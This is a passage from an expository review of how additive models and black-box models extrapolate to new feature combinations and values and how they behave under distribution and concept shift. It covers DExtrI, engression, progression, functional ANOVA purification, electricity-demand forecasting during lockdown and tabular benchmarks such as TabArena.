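Many experiments leave this kind of gap because researchers often change one thing at a time. A laboratory may test every drug alone before it tries any combinations. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) compared a NAM with an ordinary neural network on such data, training them on cases where at most one feature departed from its baseline and testing them on cases where several did. These designs cover each feature's range and connect all its values through the baseline, so an additive model can predict for every combination, though its accuracy depends on the interactions between features.

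Two of the datasets record how well cancer cells survive under different drugs. In the O'Neil screen, the training data were 11,856 measurements of 38 drugs on their own, and the test data were 358,560 measurements of pairs. The ALMANAC screen was larger, with 101 drugs, about 1.4 million single-drug measurements and 2 million measurements of combinations.

Another eight datasets contained the error rates of small neural networks under different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The researchers varied one of the five hyperparameters in each dataset at a time, with the other four at their midpoints, which gave only 39 training cases. They then tested the models on settings that differed in all five. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over ten random seeds, and includes DExtrI, the researchers' own method.

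| Data | NAM | Ordinary network | DExtrI |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug screen | 1.675 | 2.519 | 1.045 |
| ALMANAC drug screen | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Hyperparameters: australian | 3.58 | 8.54 | 3.48 |
| Hyperparameters: car | 1.35 | 4.07 | 1.26 |
| Hyperparameters: phoneme | 1.99 | 3.42 | 1.57 |
| Hyperparameters: vehicle | 1.44 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Hyperparameters: kc1 | 1.83 | 2.98 | 1.41 |
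| Hyperparameters: segment | 1.37 | 2.61 | 1.30 |
| Hyperparameters: blood transfusion | 3.12 | 2.65 | 3.38 |
| Hyperparameters: credit-g | 2.26 | 4.08 | 1.66 |

The NAM beat the ordinary network on both drug screens and on seven of the eight hyperparameter tasks, often by a wide margin. Its results also varied much less between random seeds, except on the O'Neil screen. On the "australian" task, the standard deviation of its error was 0.002, compared with 1.14 for the ordinary network. One would expect this if the training data determine an additive model's predictions for new combinations, while an ordinary network's depend largely on chance.

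The NAM beat the ordinary network but was still inaccurate. The errors on the drug screens are in units of the variance of the single-drug responses, so 1.675 is a large error. A simple linear regression did almost as well on the O'Neil data, at 1.759. The scale may be part of the problem. If two drugs each leave 40% of the cells alive and act independently, about 16% should survive both. But each drug alone lowers survival by 60 percentage points, so adding the effects gives 100% − 60% − 60% = −20%, which is impossible. On a logarithmic scale, adding the effects would give the correct 16%.

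Šola and colleagues then used six ordinary datasets that did not come from such an experiment. They trained the models on cases in which at most one feature was far from its typical value and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with three training shares for each dataset, getting larger shares by letting the other features depart further from their typical values. The table shows mean squared errors for the smallest and largest shares.

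| Data (training share) | NAM, small share | Network, small share | NAM, large share | Network, large share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul bike rentals (10%, 25%) | 1.19 | 1.76 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Power plant output (10%, 25%) | 70.2 | 21.3 | 4.37 | 4.93 |
| Airfoil noise (10%, 24%) | 15.0 | 4.54 | 11.4 | 2.51 |
| Gas turbine output (10%, 25%) | 47.0 | 7.48 | 4.08 | 0.65 |
| Californian house prices (5%, 20%) | 8.81 | 5.92 | 2.73 | 2.36 |
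| Abalone age (12%, 26%) | 10.4 | 3.26 | 1.76 | 4.62 |

Here the ordinary network was usually better, with the lower error in 13 of the 18 comparisons, counting the middle shares. On the power-plant data, the NAM's error was also about twice the network's at the middle share (25.1 against 12.9), and it was slightly lower than the network's only at the largest share. The NAM had the lower error at all three shares only on the bike rentals.

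These datasets probably break the theorem's condition on the marginal distributions. When features are correlated, few cases have one extreme value and otherwise typical ones, so the training cases may cover only the middle of each feature's range. The NAM must then extrapolate several curves at once, and the errors add up. This would fit the power-plant results, where the NAM's error fell steeply as the training share grew. Part of that fall may come from scaling, because the researchers divided the outcomes by their variance in the training data, and that variance probably grew too. On airfoil noise, more data helped the NAM much less, which suggests it missed real interactions.

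The comparison leaves out EBMs, whose curves behave quite differently beyond the range of the training data, as well as boosted trees and random forests. An ordinary neural network trained on 39 cases is also a weak representative of black-box models.

### Finding interactions in the scatter

DExtrI had the lowest average error on all six of these datasets at every training share, and it beat the NAM on eight of the ten earlier tasks. It is an additive model with extra terms for interactions, which it tries to learn from data that contain no combinations:

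Y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·x + hₖ(ε))

Here βₖ·x is a weighted sum of the features, gₖ is a curve, and ε is random noise, which hₖ rescales. Because gₖ is curved, the effect of one feature depends on the others. DExtrI adds the noise before applying gₖ, whereas most models add it at the end. As a result, the scatter of the outcomes in DExtrI carries information about the shape of gₖ.

For example, suppose the outcome at baseline has a median of 1 and quartiles of 0.5 and 2. With only the first feature switched on, the median is 2 and the quartiles are 1 and 4. With only the second switched on, the median is 3 and the quartiles are 1.5 and 6. The spread grows in proportion to the median, which suggests that the features multiply the outcome. If each feature added a fixed amount, the quartiles would stay the same distance from the median. The predicted median with both features on is therefore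 2 × 3 = 6, whereas an additive model would predict 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

Šola and colleagues prove that data of this kind can determine the outcome for every combination within the observed ranges, but only if the noise acts the way the model assumes. Among other conditions, more noise must always push the outcome in the same direction, and the curves gₖ can't be polynomials. If the scatter is only measurement error added at the end, it contains no information about interactions. The software doesn't enforce all the conditions of the proof. On the ALMANAC screen, DExtrI did worse than both the NAM and the ordinary network.

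### Values outside the training range

A model that combines components correctly still needs to have seen those components in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) reports an experiment with images made up of components, such as a foreground and a background. A network with the right structure could handle new combinations, but when the researchers left part of one component's range out of the training data, the network failed on exactly that part.

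In an additive model, the corresponding failure occurs in a single curve. Suppose a feature ranges from −2 to 2 in the training data, and its true curve there is x³/3. At x = 2, the curve has a height of 2.7 and a slope of 4. To predict at x = 4, a model might hold the curve flat, which gives 2.7, or continue it as a straight line, which gives 10.7. The table shows how far off each prediction would be for three possible shapes of the true curve beyond 2.

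| True curve beyond 2 | True value at 4 | Error if held flat | Error if continued straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as x³/3 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 10.7 |
| Continues as a straight line | 10.7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Levels off | 2.7 | 0 | 8.0 |

The training data are the same in all three cases, so even a perfect fit within the range gives no reason to prefer one continuation over the others. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) conclude in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any guarantee outside the data needs an additional assumption.

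Trees hold the curve flat beyond the last cut, because every value there ends up in the same leaf. An EBM's curves therefore level off too. Black-box models made of trees, such as random forests, behave almost the same way when one feature goes out of range and the others stay fixed. Flat curves keep predictions within reasonable limits but miss any trend that continues. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) mention in *Progression* that models of climate-related risks often hold predictions flat on purpose, or exclude cases outside the range.

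How a spline predicts beyond the training data depends on its type. A natural spline continues as a straight line, keeping the slope it has at its last point. An unrestricted cubic spline continues as a cubic, so a small error in its last section grows with the cube of the distance. Even a straight line can produce large errors, as it did on the Californian house prices, where it predicted a negative price for one extreme district.

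Neural networks also often predict in straight lines outside their training data. Many use an activation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network's output is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that such a network soon becomes linear along any line leading away from the origin. It can therefore extrapolate a linear function if the training data are varied enough, but not most curved ones. The slope outside the data depends on the few training cases near the edge and on the network's random starting weights. In *Engression* (2023), Shen and Meinshausen fitted a network to a cubic function almost perfectly between −2 and 2, but its predictions outside that range were arbitrary.

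The additive form makes this problem smaller. A NAM with 20 features and ReLU networks has 40 final slopes, one at each end of each curve, and an analyst can plot them all and correct any that look wrong. An ordinary network can have a different slope in every direction, and with 20 features there are far too many directions to check. Extreme values of two features together can also change its prediction in a way that neither would alone.

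An analyst can also calculate a range of possible values. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) limits predictions outside the data by assuming that the function's derivatives stay within the bounds they have inside the data. In the example, the slope lies between 0 and 4 within the data, and if it stays between those limits, the value at x = 4 must lie between 2.7 and 10.7. That range includes the values of two of the three true curves in the table. The third, a cubic, breaks the assumption because its slope keeps growing.

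### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen developed engression, the method on which DExtrI builds. Engression also uses the scatter of the outcomes, in this case to learn how a curve continues. The usual model of a curve with noise η is Y = g(X) + η, but engression assumes Y = g(X + η), with the noise added to the input. Suppose X is the rainfall at a weather station, X + η is the rainfall over the whole valley, and Y is the level of a nearby river. The station may never have recorded more than 50 millimetres. But on some days when it recorded 50, the valley got 70, and the river levels on those days contain information about the effect of 70 millimetres.

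To use this information, the model has to learn the full distribution of outcomes for each X and not just the average. Engression trains a neural network that takes X and random numbers as inputs and produces a simulated outcome T. The loss is

average |Y − T| − ½ · average |T − T′|

where T′ is a second simulated outcome for the same X. The first term pulls the simulated outcomes towards the real ones. The second rewards differences between simulated outcomes, so that they don't all collapse to a single value. On average, the loss is lowest when the simulated and real distributions match.

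If g always rises or always falls, engression can recover the median outcome beyond the data, roughly as far as the noise reaches. In simulations where the data ended at 2 and the noise rarely exceeded 2, its curves stayed close to the truth up to about 4, and more noise extended that distance. If the noise is actually added after g is applied, the scatter in the outcomes gives no information about g beyond the data. In the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analysed, engression then extrapolates in a straight line.

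They tested engression on pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They split each dataset at one of five points along the predictor, trained on one side and tested on the other, which gave 590 tests entirely outside the training range. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was at least 30% above that of the best method in 12% of the tests, compared with 34% for ordinary linear regression, 41% for a neural network trained on squared error and 62% for a type of random forest. Each test had only one predictor, so interactions played no part, and the network's flexibility seems to have hurt its predictions outside the training range.

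### Progression

Progression, by Buriticá and Engelke, makes no assumption about where the noise enters. It predicts how a curve continues beyond the data from the distributions of the input and the output. Suppose heavier rain always means a higher river, with little noise. Then the rainfall that occurs once in ten years produces the river level that occurs once in ten years. To predict the effect of a rainfall heavier than any on record, one can estimate how rare it is and then estimate the river level that is equally rare.

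Extreme value theory is used to estimate how often unprecedented events occur. One of its main results is that, for most common distributions, values above a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. Progression fits such a curve to the largest 10% or so of the values of X and of Y, and another to the smallest. It uses these curves to convert both variables to a common scale based on rarity. On that scale, the relation between X and the median of Y is often nearly a straight line near the edge of the data. The method extends this line and converts the result back to the original units, where it may be strongly curved.

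Progression works on one feature at a time, so it suits additive models. Buriticá and Engelke build it into backfitting, so that each time the algorithm refits a curve to the residuals, it also refits its continuation. They simulated 1,000 cases from an additive function with two features, one with a square-root curve and one with a cubic curve. They then shifted the average of one feature, increased the spread of both, or made the features strongly correlated. Progression had the lowest error in every setting, and a random forest had the highest.

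The true function in this example was additive, which suited the method. On a second function, with an interaction between two of its five features, engression did best when a feature's average shifted. Progression's additive form was wrong for this function, but it still beat the random forest.

Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to the number and size of large wildfires in Europe between 2008 and 2023 in *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory*. They use an ordinary additive model for common weather and join it smoothly to a model from extreme value theory for very high values of the features. They chose this problem because additive models are often inaccurate and very uncertain in extreme conditions, and a warmer climate will bring weather outside past records.

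## What happens when the additive assumption is wrong or the relationship changes?

Dong and Ma's guarantee for new combinations requires the true function to be additive. If it isn't, an additive model can still fit its training data almost perfectly, because its curves can approximate the effect of a missing interaction as long as the features keep occurring together in the same way. Once that pattern changes, the model can fail even though the outcome still depends on the features in the same way. Concept shift is a separate problem in which the relationship between the features and the outcome changes, so no fixed model, additive or not, can be right both before and after.

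### A product that looks like a sum

Suppose the outcome is y = x₁x₂ with no noise, and the two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation c. We can derive the best additive model in four steps.

- If the errors at some value of x₁ did not average to zero, changing the curve for x₁ there would improve the model. The errors of the best additive model therefore average to zero at every value of x₁, and likewise at every value of x₂.
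- For a given x₁, the average of x₂ is cx₁, so the average outcome is cx₁². This suggests the curves a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1), plus a constant equal to the overall average outcome, which is c.
- For a given x₁, the average of x₂² − 1 is c²(x₁² − 1). The average prediction is therefore c + a(1 + c²)(x₁² − 1).
- This has to equal cx₁², which is c + c(x₁² − 1). So a = c/(1 + c²).

The best additive model is

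c + [c/(1 + c²)](x₁² + x₂² − 2)

The outcome has variance 1 + c², and the model leaves an average squared error of (1 − c²)²/(1 + c²). At c = 0.9, the error is 0.02 and the variance 1.81, so the model explains 98.9% of the variation in a function that is a pure product. The reason is a piece of school algebra:

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The first part is additive. The second is small when the two features are nearly equal, which they usually are with a correlation of 0.9.

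If the correlation falls to zero while each feature keeps its own distribution and the outcome is still x₁x₂, the product, the constant 0.9 and the two curves are uncorrelated. The model's error is therefore the sum of their average squares, 1 + 0.81 + 0.99 = 2.80. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The table shows the results at other correlations.

| Correlation in the new data | Variance of the outcome | Error of the model fitted at 0.9 | Error of the best additive model for the new data |
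|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| −0.9 | 1.81 | 10.42 | 0.02 |

A small change in correlation does little harm here, but the error grows by a factor of 140 when the correlation disappears. For a truly additive function and a training correlation of 0.9, the error could have grown by a factor of 20 at most.

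A GA2M that contained the term x₁x₂ would have no error in any row, since the true relation never changes. But that term is hard to learn from the training data, because the two features differ by more than 1 in only 2.5% of training cases and by more than 2 in about eight in a million. After the correlation disappears, those shares rise to 48% and 16%. Boosted trees can represent the product well enough, but they would have to extrapolate to regions with almost no training data.

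Noise makes the interaction term even harder to find. If the outcome had random noise with variance 0.25, the best additive model would have an error of 0.27 and a perfect model 0.25. The FAST filter, which looks for pairs in what the single-feature curves leave unexplained, could easily miss this pair. An analyst who knows that the area of a plot is its length times its width can add the product to the model by hand. Without such knowledge, a flexible model may do no better than the additive one.

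### Decomposing a function of correlated features

When the features x₁ and x₂ are independent, the functional ANOVA decomposition of x₁x₂ contains only an interaction, but when they are correlated, the single-feature effects account for most of the same function.

If the features are independent, all the components are uncorrelated with one another. Correlated features require a weaker rule, hierarchical orthogonality, in which each component must be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of its features. For example, the pair effect f₁₂ must be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, but f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other.

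The best additive model for the product satisfies this rule, and its errors are the pair effect. When the features have a correlation of 0.9, each curve has a variance of 0.49 and the pair effect has a variance of 0.02. These add up to 1.01, but the outcome's variance is 1.81. The other 0.80 comes from the correlation between the two curves and can't be attributed to either feature alone.

Fitted models often don't follow the rule, because part of a single-feature effect can end up in a pair's heat map. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give a procedure for moving it back. It works on models whose components are tables of constants, as they are in an EBM:

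- Take the heat map for a pair and compute the weighted average of each row, using the share of cases in each cell as weights.
- Subtract that average from the row and add it to the curve of the feature that defines the rows.
- Do the same for the columns, and repeat until every row and column averages to zero.
- Move the average of each curve into the constant.

Purification adds every amount it subtracts from one part of the model to another, so the predictions stay exactly the same. One pass is enough if the weights are equal; otherwise, the amount still to be moved shrinks by at least half with each pass. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes purification as a crucial part of fitting an EBM.

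Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to an applicant's risk score if they have both poor credit and a small deposit, and adds nothing otherwise. The table shows the purified components for two populations. In one, all four combinations of credit and deposit are equally common. In the other, 45% of applicants have both problems and 45% have neither.

| Component | All combinations equally common | 90% have both or neither |
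|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Each feature, if the problem is present or absent | +0.25 or −0.25 | +0.25 or −0.25 |
| Interaction, applicants with both or neither | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Interaction, applicants with exactly one | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | 33% | 9% |

Both columns give every applicant the same score as before. But an analyst who drops minor interactions to keep a model readable might keep this one in the first population and drop it in the second. If the lender later received many applicants with exactly one of the problems, the model without the interaction would score them too high. Lengerich and colleagues therefore argue that an effect has meaning only relative to a distribution, and that analysts should say which distribution they used.

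Until recently, the theory for correlated features established that the components exist and are unique but gave no general formula for them. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, supply one for continuous features. They build each component from simple functions. For a pair, such a function is

φ(x₁)ψ(x₂) / p(x₁, x₂)

where φ and ψ are polynomials that integrate to zero over the feature's range and p is the joint density of the two features. To check the rule, multiply this by any curve g(x₁) and average over the data. Averaging multiplies by p, which cancels the denominator, and the integral of ψ is zero, so the whole average is zero. Any function with finite variance is a unique sum of such building blocks, so finding its components becomes a matter of estimating coefficients, much as in ordinary regression.

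The proof assumes that each feature has a bounded range and that no combination of values within those ranges has a density near zero. This excludes data with empty regions and the normal distributions in the product example. When a combination is rare but present, dividing by its density makes the building blocks very large, so estimates there are likely to be unstable. Ferrere and colleagues leave the accuracy of such estimates to later work.

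They also tried a simple version on six real datasets. Single-feature and pair effects reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in the predictions of XGBoost and neural networks. On Californian house prices, the figure was 86% for XGBoost, but it was only 89% for an EBM, which consists entirely of such effects. Much of the shortfall must therefore be estimation error, and the models were probably closer to sums of single-feature and pair effects than the figures suggest. However, all these percentages were measured on the original distribution of inputs, where the additive model of the product also reached 98.9%.

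### Changed explanations and changed predictions

Purifying a model changes how its function is written, so the model can look different afterward. Its predictions stay the same for every possible input, so purification can't make them more or less robust to a shift.

Correlated features can also produce two different functions that agree on the training data. Zhang and colleagues show this with simulated data in which the outcome depends on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆. A fourth feature, X₃, has no direct effect, but X₅ is nearly equal to its square. A NAM that used the right three features had a typical error of 0.528. One that used X₃ in place of X₅ had 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The two models attribute the outcome to different features, and the data provide little basis for choosing between them. But if the relationship between X₃ and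 X₅ changed, only the model that used X₅ would remain accurate.

One remedy penalises a NAM for correlation between its shape functions. If two features are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily uses one and ignores the other. This makes the plots tidier but could make the predictions more fragile. If a lender's two credit scores have always agreed and the model uses only one, an error in that score shifts the prediction twice as much as it would if the model weighted both equally. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty removed the linear correlation between the shape functions but not their dependence on each other.

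### When the relation itself changes

Suppose applicants with a given income, debt and credit score used to default 10% of the time and now default 20% of the time. Any single function of these features, with or without interactions, gives these applicants the same prediction in both periods, so it can't match both rates. A prediction of 15% misses each rate by five points, and any other prediction misses one of them by more. In general, if the two rates differ by D, any single prediction misses at least one of them by D/2 or more.

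Such a change can also be hard to notice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained networks for tabular data, simulated concept shift by swapping the class labels of test cases while leaving the features alone. Accuracy collapsed, but a detector monitoring the inputs generally found nothing unusual. The exception was a dataset where the swapping had also slightly changed the inputs. A bank that monitors only its applicants' features will therefore miss a pure concept shift until the outcomes arrive.

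Missing features are a common cause of apparent changes in the relationship. Suppose 70% of graduates who speak good English earn above some threshold, and 40% of other graduates do. Where 90% of graduates speak good English, 67% of all graduates earn above the threshold. Where only 30% do, the figure is 49%. If the table has no column for language, the relationship between education and income seems to have changed, but with that column, the same difference would be a covariate shift.

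Liu and colleagues found a real case of this. A model trained to predict high incomes in California lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because of concept shift. The largest differences were among graduates in business and education jobs, which suggested that language might matter. When the researchers added English proficiency from the census, the loss fell to 2.1 points. Adding it made no significant difference in South Dakota.

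An omitted interaction affects an additive model in much the same way. In the product example, the outcome always equals x₁x₂, but the best curves for x₁ and x₂ change with the correlation between them. This covariate shift looks like a concept shift to someone who sees only the additive model.

### How common concept shift is

Separating the two kinds of shift requires cases that could have come from either population. Liu and colleagues therefore give extra weight to combinations of features that are reasonably common in both, and compare outcomes there. By this measure, concept shift caused most of the loss in 87% of the pairs of populations, and in 70% of the pairs it caused over 60%.

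Both figures cover only pairs in which accuracy fell sharply. Liu and colleagues found much less concept shift in older benchmarks that compare demographic groups. In those benchmarks, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also treats concept shift as common and covers 7,650 shifts between places. It adds little independent evidence, though, because it uses three of the same census datasets.

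Business data give a more mixed picture. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of eight prediction tasks from company records as mainly covariate shift and the other four as covariate shift combined with concept shift. This classification is based on changes in the inputs, in the frequency of outcomes and in accuracy, which are only indirect signs that the relation changed. Concept shift is also hard to measure in principle. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) notes that the usual definition doesn't work where the old and new inputs don't overlap, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one. Concept shift is evidently common in tabular data about people in different places, but nobody has a reliable figure for how common it is in tabular data generally.

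No type of model offered much protection. In six of the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues studied closely, tree ensembles such as XGBoost did well on the new data, but they lost as much accuracy as other models. The ranking of models varied from one shift to the next, especially under strong concept shift. The models included logistic regression but not EBMs or NAMs. Wang and colleagues also tested methods that train a model for the worst case over a range of distributions, which did no better than ordinary training. A small amount of data from the new place was more useful. For five kinds of model, accuracy improved more with 250 cases from the group where the relationship had changed most than with 250 cases chosen at random.

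### Stable and unstable features

The choice of features can matter more than whether the model includes interactions between them. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) distinguishes causes of the outcome from features that are merely associated with it. If someone intervenes on the features, the outcome's relation to its causes stays the same, but its relation to other features, such as its consequences, may change.

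Suppose a bank wants to estimate how much financial trouble its borrowers are in. Loss of income, x, causes trouble, and the number of reminder letters the bank has sent, s, is a consequence of it. Let trouble be y = x + e, where x and e are independent, each with variance 1, and let s = y + u, where the independent noise u has variance 0.25. The best prediction from both features is 0.2x + 0.8s, with an average squared error of 0.2. A model that uses only x has an error of 1.

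The bank then starts sending letters by a rule unrelated to trouble, though the number of letters varies as much as before. The first model's error rises to 3.08, while the second's stays at 1. Both models are linear, and therefore additive, and they differ only in whether they use the letters. If trouble instead depended on the product of two causes, a model that included that interaction but not the letters would also keep its error of 1.

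An additive model therefore gains no robustness from its form if one of its curves depends on an unstable feature. A black-box model that uses only stable features would be safer, although less accurate while the old rule for letters lasted. This argument assumes that the data include every cause of the outcome. The case of English proficiency suggests that the data often omit some causes, and then even the relation between the outcome and its recorded causes may change.

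### Updating one component at a time

Defenders of additive models can reply that a model can be updated. If employers allow remote work and flats near the station lose part of their premium, an analyst could rescale the curve for distance to the station and leave the rest alone. Rescaling also takes little data. With ten features of ten bands each, re-estimating an additive model means finding 91 values, but rescaling all its curves means finding only 11. With 100 new cases, the variance formula σ²·m/n gives an added error of 0.11σ² for rescaling and 0.91σ² for re-estimating.

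Electricity forecasters have tested this. The French supplier EDF predicts demand with an additive model that includes some joint effects, using the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, demand fell and every day began to look like a Saturday. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, kept the shape of each component and gave it a multiplier that could change over time:

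yₜ = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise, with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + a small random change

Here f(xₜ) lists the values of the components at time t, and θₜ lists their multipliers. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, compares each forecast with actual demand and corrects the multipliers. It corrects a multiplier most when the multiplier is still uncertain and its component was far from its average at the time. The table gives the average percentage error.

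| Version of the model | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Multipliers change gradually | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Same, with a sudden change allowed when lockdown began | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| All curves adjusted | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |

Rescaling the curves worked slightly better than adjusting the curves themselves. But for the best version, someone had to specify when the break occurred, and even then its error in the first month was twice the error before lockdown. In the first two days, when there was hardly any French data, Obst and colleagues did better by using corrections from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Those corrections later made the forecasts worse because demand recovered faster in Italy.

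The lockdown study had no black-box model for comparison. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) included one in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, which forecast demand in an undisclosed region in early 2021. They froze every layer of a small neural network except the last, whose weights they updated just like the multipliers of an additive model. The table shows each model's average error in megawatts under the best of six update settings.

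| Model | Trained on data up to 2019 | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive model with curves | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 16.7 | 12.3 |

Without updating, the network was clearly better than both additive models, although the curved one had been slightly better than the network just before the pandemic. Updating nearly halved the additive models' errors and brought all three models' errors close together. A random forest, which has no such multipliers, still had an error of 15.0 when the researchers retrained it every day. The test covered only 30 days in one region, but it shows that a black-box model can be updated in parts too. All the models in the table also received a correction based on their most recent errors, which doesn't change the model itself or depend on its form. This correction cut the fixed network's error by 57%.

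During the energy crisis of 2022–23, French electricity demand fell about 10% below what the weather and the calendar would suggest. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) found that a fixed additive model was off by 3.5% on average, two versions of a random forest by 3.5% and 3.0%, and an additive model with gradually updated multipliers by 1.9%. The paper did not test an updated black-box model. Adding the number of people at work, estimated from mobile phone data, reduced the error to 3.3% for the fixed additive model, 2.7% for both forests and 1.7% for the updated additive model.

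Updating partly makes up for a missing feature, which may be why the updated model had less to gain in absolute terms than the forests. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) reports a similar result from Great Britain, where removing two hard-to-obtain features did less harm to an updated additive model than to a fixed one.

Someone still has to decide how quickly each multiplier may change. The model lags behind events if the multipliers change too slowly and follows noise if they change too fast. Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, call the effect of these settings on accuracy huge and use an automated search to choose them. De Vilmarest and Goude altered their strategy several times during the competition, and calculated afterwards that leaving it alone would have reduced their error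 from 10.84 megawatts to 10.51.

Rescaling can't create an interaction that the model lacks. In the product example, updating would reduce the additive model's error to the values in the last column of the table. If the correlation changed from 0.9 to −0.9, the multipliers would turn negative and the model would be nearly perfect again. If the correlation disappeared, the multipliers would shrink to zero and the model would predict the same value for every case.

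Updating also depends on learning the outcomes quickly. A grid operator knows last week's demand by Monday, but a mortgage lender may wait years to find out which of this month's borrowers will default, and until then it has little basis for changing its curves.

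## What do comparisons on tabular and scientific data show?

Unlike a grid operator, who can correct a model every week, many users have to choose one before conditions change and then keep it for years. The best guide for them would be a study that ran EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks on many datasets, before and after a real shift. Some large studies compare additive and black-box models without a shift, while others test a shift but include only interpretable models or only black boxes. Ecologists have come closest to the full comparison, because they use both kinds of model to predict where species live.

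### How far behind additive models start

An additive model that starts well behind its rival has to lose much less performance to end up ahead. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, measured the starting gap on 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053, with 748 to 150,000 rows each. They ran 16 models, most of them with one default setting and 200 random ones, and also combined each model's settings into an ensemble. They rated the results with Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

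The last column of the table shows how much lower the best method's error was on average across the datasets, using the tuned and ensembled versions.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
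| XGBoost | 1229 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points means that it should beat an EBM on about 80% of datasets. The EBM should beat a random forest on 63% and a linear model on 90%. The gap between LightGBM and the EBM looks smaller when measured in errors, since the last column implies that the EBM's error is typically about 7% higher.

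Other researchers see hardly any gap. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. TabArena's results are consistent with this, since a version of the EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets. But even without a strict trade-off, an interpretable model can still be less accurate on most datasets.

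Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. *GAM(E) CHANGER OR NOT?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by largely the same group, compared five models built on additive constraints with six standard ones on 12 datasets, mostly at default or recommended settings. In TabArena, the EBM is about level with LightGBM and XGBoost at default settings, but tuning and ensembling add 90 points to the EBM's score and 326 to LightGBM's. A study without tuning will therefore make the EBM look more competitive than it is against carefully tuned models, though CatBoost is far ahead of the EBM even at default settings.

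Erickson and colleagues kept only datasets suited to a random split into training and test data, and excluded 68 that were not. Their scores therefore measure the gap only before a shift.

### Sixteen interpretable methods under shift

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested EBMs under shift in what they believe is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far. They used 216 real datasets from a public collection, 137 with numerical outcomes (regression) and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes (classification). They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four appear in both groups.

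| Method | Regression | Classification | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Yes | Yes | Additive, with very few pairs |
| IGANN | Yes | Yes | Additive, with curves from neural networks |
| Linear regression, LASSO, generalised linear model | Yes | – | Additive, straight lines only |
| Logistic regression | – | Yes | Additive, straight lines only |
| Naive Bayes | – | Yes | Additive on the log-odds scale |
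| Polynomial regression | Yes | – | Powers and products of features |
| Symbolic regression | Yes | – | A formula found by searching |
| Decision tree | Yes | Yes | One tree, at most six questions deep |
| GOSDT | – | Yes | One small tree, optimised as a whole |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | Copies the outcomes of similar cases |

IGANN starts with a straight line for each feature and bends it only where needed to fit the data. LASSO is linear regression with a penalty that removes weak features. Symbolic regression tries formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and favors short ones. Billa and colleagues tuned the EBM's interaction setting only over values from 0 to 2, so it was close to a plain additive model.

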